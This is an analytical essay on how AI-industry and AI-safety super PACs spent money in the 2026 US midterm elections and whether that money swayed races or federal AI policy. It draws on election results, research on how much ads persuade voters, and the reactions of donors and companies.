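Party explains nearly all of the AI networks' results. Post-election tallies list 11 races in which one of the two main networks spent money and a Republican faced a Democrat or an independent, and the Republican lost 10 of them. This pattern held whether Leading the Future or Public First spent the money, and whether it was spent on the Republican or the Democrat. Alliance for a Better Future's four Republican Senate candidates, including those in Iowa and Kansas, also lost. In total, Republicans lost 14 of these 15 races.

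In Florida's 25th District, the two networks backed opposing candidates. Public First spent more than three times as much on Singer as Think Big spent on Moskowitz, and Singer lost. But the sums were small for a House race, and Moskowitz was both the incumbent and a Democrat.

Nebraska is the exception to the party pattern. Fairshake spent $13.5 million there against Ricketts's opponent, the independent Dan Osborn. That was about 50 times what Public First had spent on Ricketts in the primary. The money might have saved Ricketts, but a much larger sum failed to save Husted in Ohio. Osborn also ran without a party label, so voters who wanted to elect a Democrat had no Democratic name to look for.

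### Did data centers cost Graham her seat?

The strongest evidence that voters were angry about AI comes from 41 local ballot measures on data centers. Fortune reported that voters went against the industry in 40 of them, by an average margin of 49 points. The measures were in 10 states, and almost 20 were in Ohio. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

A margin of 49 points means about three voters in four wanted restrictions, so a lot of Republicans must have agreed with Democrats in many of these places. The measures were probably in communities where somebody had proposed a data center and residents had organized against it, so the figure may overstate opposition elsewhere. These voters were also deciding only about data centers, while in a Senate race a voter who dislikes data centers may care more about abortion, taxes or the president.

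*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concludes that anger over data centers helped fuel the Democratic victories. Hashim disagrees, at least in part, because he thinks AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, which seems to support Chow. But *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that more voters said the same of other issues, including government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. A voter can call any number of issues a major factor, and the answer doesn't show which ones changed their vote.

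The data center issue could still have helped Democrats a little in many places. *Newsweek* scored members of Congress on AI from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster). On data centers, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, according to Rouhandeh. Voters who opposed data centers had some reason to prefer Democrats, regardless of what AI super PACs did.

South Carolina is the best place to look for a larger effect, because Andrews made data centers and the money behind Graham central to her campaign. Donald Trump carried the state by about 18 points in 2024, so Andrews's win by more than 4 points was a shift of about 22 points. Similar states moved about as far in 2026, though. The Bench's *RE* (2026), a memo from a group that recruits Democratic candidates, reports shifts of 21 points in Kansas and 25.5 points in Texas, where Democrats also won Senate seats. AI groups had spent little in Kansas,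 and the late outside spending for the Republican in Texas came from crypto.

If voters had punished Graham heavily for supporting AI, South Carolina should have shifted further than those states, but it didn't. The comparison is rough because the Kansas and Texas candidates were among the strongest Democrats running that year, and Graham's ads may have won back some of the votes she lost to the attacks. The shift is still consistent with her losing a few points over AI, which alone could have decided the race.

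The money connected her with data centers, but so did her statement in an August debate that "we need to build data centers". Andrews could have attacked her on the subject even without the money. Andrews's closing statement to *Newsweek* mentioned data centers along with lower costs, health care and ending the war.

### Stronger candidates

Some Democrats may have won because they were unusually good candidates. The Bench says that 15 of its 16 candidates had won or were leading the day after the election, and that they did better than other Democrats in similar races. One of them, Johnny Garcia, ran in Texas's 35th District against De La Cruz, the Republican on whom Public First spent the most. The Bench calculates that Garcia improved on the 2024 result there by 21.3 points.

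These figures need the same caution as a super PAC's win rate. The Bench chose its candidates, presumably because it thought they could win, and a comparison with 2024 includes the national swing that helped every Democrat. The memo also says that 33 Democrats had won or were leading in seats that Trump had carried by at least 10 points. Only eight of them were Bench candidates, so the other 25 did so without the group's help.

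But the shifts it reports range from 14.1 points for two House candidates in Florida and South Carolina to 42.1 for Bobby Pulido in Texas. A national swing can't explain that range by itself. Local conditions must account for some of it, and the candidates probably do too. In Alabama's 2nd District, where Public First had helped the Republican, Shomari Figures won even though the legislature had redrawn the seat to favor his opponents. He had the advantages of incumbency and a good year for his party.

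### What campaign ads can do

Political scientists have tested campaign persuasion by randomly choosing which voters a campaign contacts and comparing them with voters it leaves alone. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman collected 49 such field experiments, including nine of their own, in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Their best estimate of the average effect on whom people vote for in a general election is zero.

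There were exceptions. Contact long before an election sometimes changed opinions, but the change faded before people voted. Campaigns also had some success when they faced an opponent with an unusually unpopular position and made the effort to identify voters who could be persuaded by hearing about it. Persuasion worked better in primaries and ballot measure campaigns. Most of the experiments tested mail, phone calls and home visits, so they are weaker evidence about television and online ads, on which AI super PACs spent much of their money.

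Later studies suggest that political ads have a small but nonzero effect on votes. In 59 experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign, published in 2020, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck showed people real political ads and found that a single ad changed vote choice by less than one percentage point on average. The effect varied little by type of ad or viewer. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), John Sides, Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw studied election results from 2000 to 2018, partly by comparing neighboring counties that get their television from different cities and therefore see different numbers of political ads. They found that advertising more than an opponent won votes, and won many more in races for Congress and state offices than in presidential races.

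What voters already know probably explains much of this. Broockman and Kalla found that in the 2020 election, information about Joe Biden changed more minds than information about Donald Trump, whom most people had already formed an opinion of. In a general election for Congress, voters who have never heard of a candidate still have a good idea of how she will vote from the party label on the ballot, and an ad adds little to what they know.

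In a primary, voters can't use party labels to choose between candidates. They also give up less by switching candidates, since the candidates tend to agree on most issues. Leading the Future and Public First spent most of their money on primaries, so it at least went to races where research suggests it could sway voters.

Crypto's record is consistent with this, since the candidates crypto groups backed won close primaries much more often than close general elections. But the groups may have been better at picking likely winners in primaries, and in November the national swing hurt the many Republicans they supported.

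Ads had a better chance of swaying voters in Graham's race than in most Senate races, because she had been in office only since July and voters knew her less well than they would a long-serving senator. This also made them more open to the attacks on her.

### How much so few races can show

The results show that AI money didn't guarantee victory and couldn't protect a candidate from a national swing as large as the one in 2026. They don't show that the money had no effect, because Graham might have lost by more without it. They don't show that it backfired either, because Republicans without AI support also lost in places where their party normally wins.

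There are far too few races to measure a small effect. Fairshake won 10 of 18 competitive races, which is about what chance would produce, since 18 coin flips would give at least 10 heads about 41% of the time. Leading the Future lost three races by Gage's count, which would happen one time in eight if each race were a coin toss.

Suppose a network enters only close races, and without its money the results would be spread evenly between a five-point loss and a five-point win. If its ads improved each candidate's margin by one point, they would change the winner in one race out of ten, raising the network's win rate from 50% to 60%. It would take nearly 200 races to tell that difference reliably from luck, and the two AI networks together had about a dozen close races in November. Those races also weren't independent tests, because the same national swing affected all of them.

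Close primaries, such as those of Bores and Valerie Foushee, are better places to look for an effect, but each has complications. In Colorado, safety-aligned donors supplied nearly $3 million for Rutinel's primary, and he won the seat in November. If that money won him the nomination, it also helped decide who went to Congress, but another Democrat might well have beaten Evans with the same swing.

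A super PAC could get a clear answer by running a randomized experiment with its ads. In early 2006, Governor Rick Perry's reelection campaign in Texas let Alan Gerber and three other political scientists choose at random where and when its first television ads would run. The ads raised Perry's support by several points, but most of that gain disappeared within about a week. None of the AI super PACs is known to have run a similar experiment.

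## How did campaign money change the choices of AI safety advocates?

Leading the Future's launch prompted some AI safety advocates to fund election campaigns as well as research and lobbying. They hoped to protect friendly lawmakers, gain access to new ones and get voters interested in AI. Federal policy moved their way in 2026, but there is little evidence that their election spending was the reason. More of the change came from more capable models and a midterm election decided mostly by other issues.

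### What advocates did before August 2025

Most advocates had tried to persuade people already in office. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, in which they ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That July, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified about the dangers to a Senate subcommittee.

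Much of this work came from charities organized under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts, but in return the charities can lobby only within limits and can't support or oppose candidates at all. Their staff could tell a senator that a bill was dangerous but couldn't urge voters to replace him.

Some advocates already had more freedom to lobby than others. The Center for AI Safety had a lobbying arm that co-sponsored California's SB 1047, and Brad Carson led a 501(c)(4) called Americans for Responsible Innovation before he helped found Public First Action. But these groups worked on bills and largely stayed out of elections.

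Their record was mixed. They helped get SB 1047 through the California legislature but couldn't stop Governor Newsom's veto. In the last days of June 2025, when Senators Blackburn and Cruz had agreed on a softer ban on state AI laws, Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, wrote that the AI safety movement should ask why it "keeps losing every single major policy fight". The ban was dead within a day, and he had to admit his embarrassment in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

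The 99–1 vote showed that advocates could win without election money when conservative activists, children's groups and musicians wanted the same thing. Leading the Future didn't exist yet, so the vote didn't test whether advocates could beat opponents with $100 million to spend on elections.

### The case for spending

Carson argued that advocates have to help defend lawmakers who sponsor safety bills, because a lawmaker who expects an $8 million attack for doing so may drop the bill, however good the research behind it is. Anthropic gave a related reason for its first gift, according to Michigan Public. It did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while AI policy took shape, and it pointed to the vast resources already flowing to political organizations. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people compare ways of doing good with their money, urged readers to support Alex Bores.

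Bores lost, even though Public First's network spent at least 1.6 times as much on him as Leading the Future spent against him. That is a discouraging amount to spend on a failed defense, but Leading the Future isn't known to have attacked anyone else on that scale. Its strategists may have decided that attacks were a poor use of money once the other side was willing to respond. They may also have been deterred by AI's unpopularity, which would have made further attacks unattractive even if Public First had never existed.

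The second argument is that politicians listen to the people who help them win. Ordinary lobbying was cheap compared with campaign spending. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported that Meta spent $5.8 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia $1.9 million, Anthropic $1.01 million and OpenAI $920,000. At that rate, the $40 million that Anthropic later gave Public First Action would have funded its own lobbying for about ten years. The company evidently thought an outside group could do something its lobbyists couldn't, even with a ban on using the gifts for elections.

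OpenAI, by contrast, chose not to give to political action committees or 501(c)(4)s. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, told employees this in February 2026, the week Anthropic announced its first gift. He told CNN's Gold, in *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs*, that the company wanted to keep control of its political spending. Nothing suggests that OpenAI lost access to lawmakers as a result, though some of them may have credited or blamed it for Greg Brockman's donation.

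Public First's access to politicians is also worth less because most of the Republicans it backed in November lost. The Democrats it backed did well, but they joined such a large majority that a few extra votes will rarely decide anything. They could still be useful if they get seats on the committees that write AI bills.

Advocates' third hope was that expensive races would draw public attention to AI safety. The Manhattan primary drew attention to Bores and the RAISE Act. Elsewhere, the networks' own ads rarely mentioned AI, so they can't have taught voters much about it. Candidates and parties did far more to raise the issue. The Tech Oversight Project cites estimates that campaigns spent about $60 million on ads that mentioned AI or holding tech companies accountable, nearly as much as the AI super PACs spent in total on congressional races.

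Those campaigns mostly talked about electricity bills, data centers and corruption, although some ads did warn of AI's dangers or call for protecting children. The winners' speeches collected in *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) had a similar emphasis. Sherrod Brown told his supporters in Ohio, "I do not work for data centers," and Annie Andrews said that communities should make their own decisions rather than leave them to billionaires and data center companies. Hendrix chose speeches that mentioned technology, so we can't tell from them how common the subject was, but even in these speeches the winners seldom discussed safety plans for frontier models.

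### The case against, and the replies

A spending race favors the side with more money. Andreessen Horowitz alone gave Leading the Future $50 million, almost twice what Public First's party arms spent on independent expenditures over the whole cycle, and Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races. Advocates who answer every attack could run out of money while their opponents can still add more.

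By Molly White's count, the two sides spent about the same on congressional races in 2026, and Leading the Future's big donors gave it nothing more after February. Public First also doesn't have to match every dollar, as long as it can make an attack expensive. But Leading the Future's donors could decide to give more in the next election. Andreessen Horowitz could repeat its $50 million in 2028, while Public First would have to raise most of its election money again from donors other than Anthropic.

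Anthropic had supplied about 40% of Public First Action's money by late July, and this dependence could make the group reluctant to support a rule that Anthropic opposed. The Campaign Legal Center doesn't distinguish much between the two camps. It describes "Big AI" as a very small group of companies, executives and investors, and compares their political spending with that of the oil and drug industries.

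Public First can answer that Anthropic's money can't be used for elections and that most of Public First's funds come from others. Guardrails Alliance has a more independent base of unions, parents and tech workers. In July, some OpenAI employees announced that they were jointly giving it over $200,000, although their company's president backs the other side. Sneha Revanur, the founder of Encode AI, told Inc. (2026) that this showed employees felt free to "criticize and even flatly oppose the actions of their leaders". The donation was brave, but $200,000 is 1% of one of Anthropic's gifts. A public fight with Anthropic over a bill would be better evidence of Public First's independence than any restriction on the money.

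Election spending can also tie AI safety to one party. By October 2026 the Democrats had made AI a campaign issue. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) reported a $4 million purchase of AI ads aimed at Republicans in four swing House districts. The Tech Oversight Project told Democrats that going back to "Silicon Valley fundraisers" would betray their voters and hurt the party in 2028. Republicans who hear AI rules presented as a Democratic cause may start opposing them for partisan reasons, and advocates need some Republican votes in the Senate.

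Public First tried to keep AI safety from becoming partisan by having a former congressman from each party run it and by starting a project for conservatives. About 70% of its super PAC spending on candidates still went through its Democratic arm, mainly because of Bores. The parties would probably have fought over data centers anyway, and Republicans who objected to federal preemption, such as the state legislators who wrote to Trump in March, did not need a super PAC to prompt them. The issue had not become entirely partisan even after the election, when Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote an article for Transformer headed *Republicans can help America win the AI race safely*.

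Some voters also distrust any AI money. The Data for Progress poll suggested that an AI super PAC's help could lose a candidate votes, and its question didn't exempt groups that favor safety. In October, *AI Has Become a Punching Bag* (Dayen, 2026) reported that even the industry's richest donors were holding back because their money might hurt candidates more than it helped.

Some evidence suggests that the damage is small. Bores's share of the vote against Lasher hardly changed while his rivals attacked him over his AI donors, and most voters never find out who paid for an ad. But the AI safety movement wants AI companies to disclose more, so it would be awkward for it to argue that voters won't notice who paid.

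The last objection is that the money could have done more good elsewhere. Suppose Public First's $13 million raised Bores's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, which is probably generous. Each extra seat would then cost $130 million on average ($13 million ÷ 0.10). That seat would also go to a more expert supporter of AI rules in place of another supporter, because the alternative was Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same law. The same money could have paid for years of lobbying, technical advice to state legislators, or research. Donors could also have deducted gifts to a charity, but they can't deduct political gifts.

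Defenders of the spending would say this leaves out its effect on everyone who was watching. No legislator is known to have said that they went ahead with a safety bill because they saw somebody defend Bores, but some might have. If five did, the $13 million looks like much better value.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the tech industry, recommends that AI researchers and advocates instead work with popular movements against concentrated wealth and focus on issues that people face in their own lives. The local votes against data centers suggest that this can work, but the same voters might not turn out for a law on reporting incidents at frontier AI labs. A campaign against tech billionaires would also appeal more to Democrats than to the Republican senators whose votes a federal law may need.

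### Did election money change federal policy?

Congress twice refused to override state AI laws before the safety-aligned super PACs reported spending on any race, so their election spending can't explain either refusal. The Senate rejected a moratorium on those laws in July 2025, and Republican leaders gave up on adding preemption to the defense bill in December, even though Leading the Future's nonprofit had advertised for it.

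After Trump's December order against state AI laws, the White House kept pushing with a framework that urged Congress to override the burdensome ones. The most serious attempt at a compromise was the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It combined federal rules for frontier developers with preemption of state laws, an exchange that both super PAC networks said they could accept in principle. In June, Transformer published *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, and Congress had not passed the bill by the election.

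The networks may have made members of Congress more willing to seek a compromise, since either extreme position could attract hostile ads. There is no direct evidence of this. No sponsor is known to have credited or blamed campaign money, and Blackburn had asked for the same bargain, federal protections in exchange for preemption, before Leading the Future existed.

Trump's change of direction is even harder to attribute to the super PACs. In June 2026 he signed an order for a voluntary system that gives the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Biden's revoked order had made reporting mandatory. The new order disclaims any licensing requirement, but on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model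 Licensing System*, a Lawfare article from October, argues that the result is licensing in practice.

This was closer to what safety advocates wanted than anything else the administration had done, but they had little to do with it. Concern about what the newest models could do explains it much better than concern about campaign ads. Most of Public First's money was going to a Democrat in Manhattan that month, and Leading the Future's donors wanted lighter rules. The government also used a national security power against the company that had given the most to the safety-aligned side.

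OpenAI gave the same reason for changing its position. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published in September, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements and said that states should keep legislating until Congress acts. He endorsed four California bills, on independent safety assessments, AI auditors, children's use of companion chatbots, and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. He wrote that OpenAI had not supported some of them before but reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities". He also wanted governments to agree on when AI development should slow or stop.

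Lehane wrote that states could converge on common rules and create a national standard for Congress to adopt later, which he called "reverse federalism". This was a considerable shift, since he had reportedly discussed Leading the Future with Andreessen Horowitz before its launch. It also weakened the network's main argument, because a frontier developer that endorses this route can hardly regard every state law as a threat.

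When a company changes its mind, it has obvious reasons to credit new evidence rather than political pressure. The pressure on OpenAI is partly on record, and much of it came from inside the company. According to Inc., employees questioned Lehane at a meeting in May about OpenAI's relationship with Leading the Future. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that on June 1 the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed employees a preview of a public statement on the subject. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published that day, OpenAI stated that it had given nothing to any super PAC and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI".

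Campaign money affected one major AI company, though not in the way its donors intended. The gift from Brockman, OpenAI's president, caused enough anger among employees that the company publicly distanced itself from the network he had helped fund. It is unknown whether that anger also contributed to the September policy.

### What the new Congress may do

The day after the election, Hashim predicted that in the first months of 2027 Congress would pass a stronger law than the FRONTIER Act. He expected it to set strict safety standards, require developers to have their most powerful models tested and approved before release, and override fewer state laws. One reason he gave was that members of Congress would be less afraid of the industry after Leading the Future had lost its one competitive race and safety-aligned groups had won big.

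Members may well draw that conclusion, although the national swing explains those results better than anything the super PACs did. Hashim's prediction depends more on the size of the Democratic majorities than on the fear of attack ads. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to its clients, counts 256 Democratic seats in the House and 55 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so Democrats would need five Republican votes. Hashim, writing before all the results were in, thought they might need four.

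Trump's signature is the larger obstacle. By WilmerHale's figures, Democrats would need 12 Republican senators and 34 House Republicans to override a veto if every member voted. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a bill after such a bad defeat, particularly if AI companies soften their opposition, but he admits nothing is certain with Trump. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that her party can't wait for a new president in 2028. Polls support her claim that voters backed AI guardrails, but few people chose a member of Congress for that reason.

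Congress can investigate without Trump's signature. WilmerHale expects the new majorities to use hearings and subpoenas to examine chip exports to China, the military's use of AI, and how frontier developers test and monitor their models. It also expects questions about the government's AI safety institute, which the administration has renamed twice. Congress will likely also examine the companies' financial ties to the administration, including donations for the White House ballroom. Companies that gave money to gain influence with Republicans may have to explain those payments to Democrats.

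Advocates will have more opportunities in 2027 to do what they did before the super PACs, such as testifying and advising on bills. The main reason is a change in party control that AI money didn't decide.

### How the donors judged the results

Brockman had lost interest well before the general election. Leading the Future had said that he and his wife would give $50 million, half of it in 2026. They never gave the second half, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). Brockman said in a May interview that he didn't agree with all of the network's spending decisions, and in June he told OpenAI's staff that he felt terrible that it had become "so much of a distraction for people here". Guardrails Alliance attributed his decision to pressure from inside and outside the company.

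The missing gift also helps explain the network's confusing totals. The Brockmans' promised $50 million and Andreessen Horowitz's $50 million would together make up nearly all of the "more than $100 million" the network announced at its launch. If the network counted both, about a quarter of the announced money was promised but never given.

In an October interview with Politico, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (Charles, 2026) presented this as a confession. But Altman isn't among Leading the Future's reported donors, and OpenAI had spent the summer distancing itself from the network, so he risked little by criticizing the spending. He was also speaking a month before the general election. His remark is better evidence of how embarrassing the money had become than of whether it won votes.

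Anthropic showed no such regret and gave Public First Action a second $20 million four weeks after Bores lost. That money can't go to elections, so the gift is stronger evidence of Anthropic's confidence in lobbying and public education than of its view of super PACs. Andreessen Horowitz, the largest donor on either side, has not said publicly whether it regrets its donations.

### Plans for 2027 and 2028

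According to Stan, Leading the Future has just over $20 million left for its next campaigns, enough for two the size of its campaign against Bores, with a few million to spare. Unless Andreessen Horowitz or someone else gives again, that is too little to frighten the hundreds of members of Congress who might vote for an AI bill.

There are no regular congressional elections in 2027, although Virginia, New Jersey, Louisiana and Mississippi will elect state legislators. Both networks therefore have more to gain from influencing the federal bill than from spending on races. Public First Action is well placed to do this because Anthropic's restricted gifts can pay for public education and policy work. Its $15 million project for conservatives might also help find the Republican senators a bill would need. Leading the Future has a reason to settle quickly, because it could probably get broader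 preemption from this Congress than Democrats would offer in January.

If Congress passes a law in 2027, the networks will have less to fight about in 2028, or will fight about how to amend it. If it doesn't, the presidential race will give both sides a reason to raise more money. Another article in the same series as Trahan's is about an AI "money machine" preparing for a huge 2028 election. Leading the Future's $20 million would be poorly spent on a presidential campaign, since ads move fewer votes there than in races for Congress. It would still have the most effect in congressional primaries.
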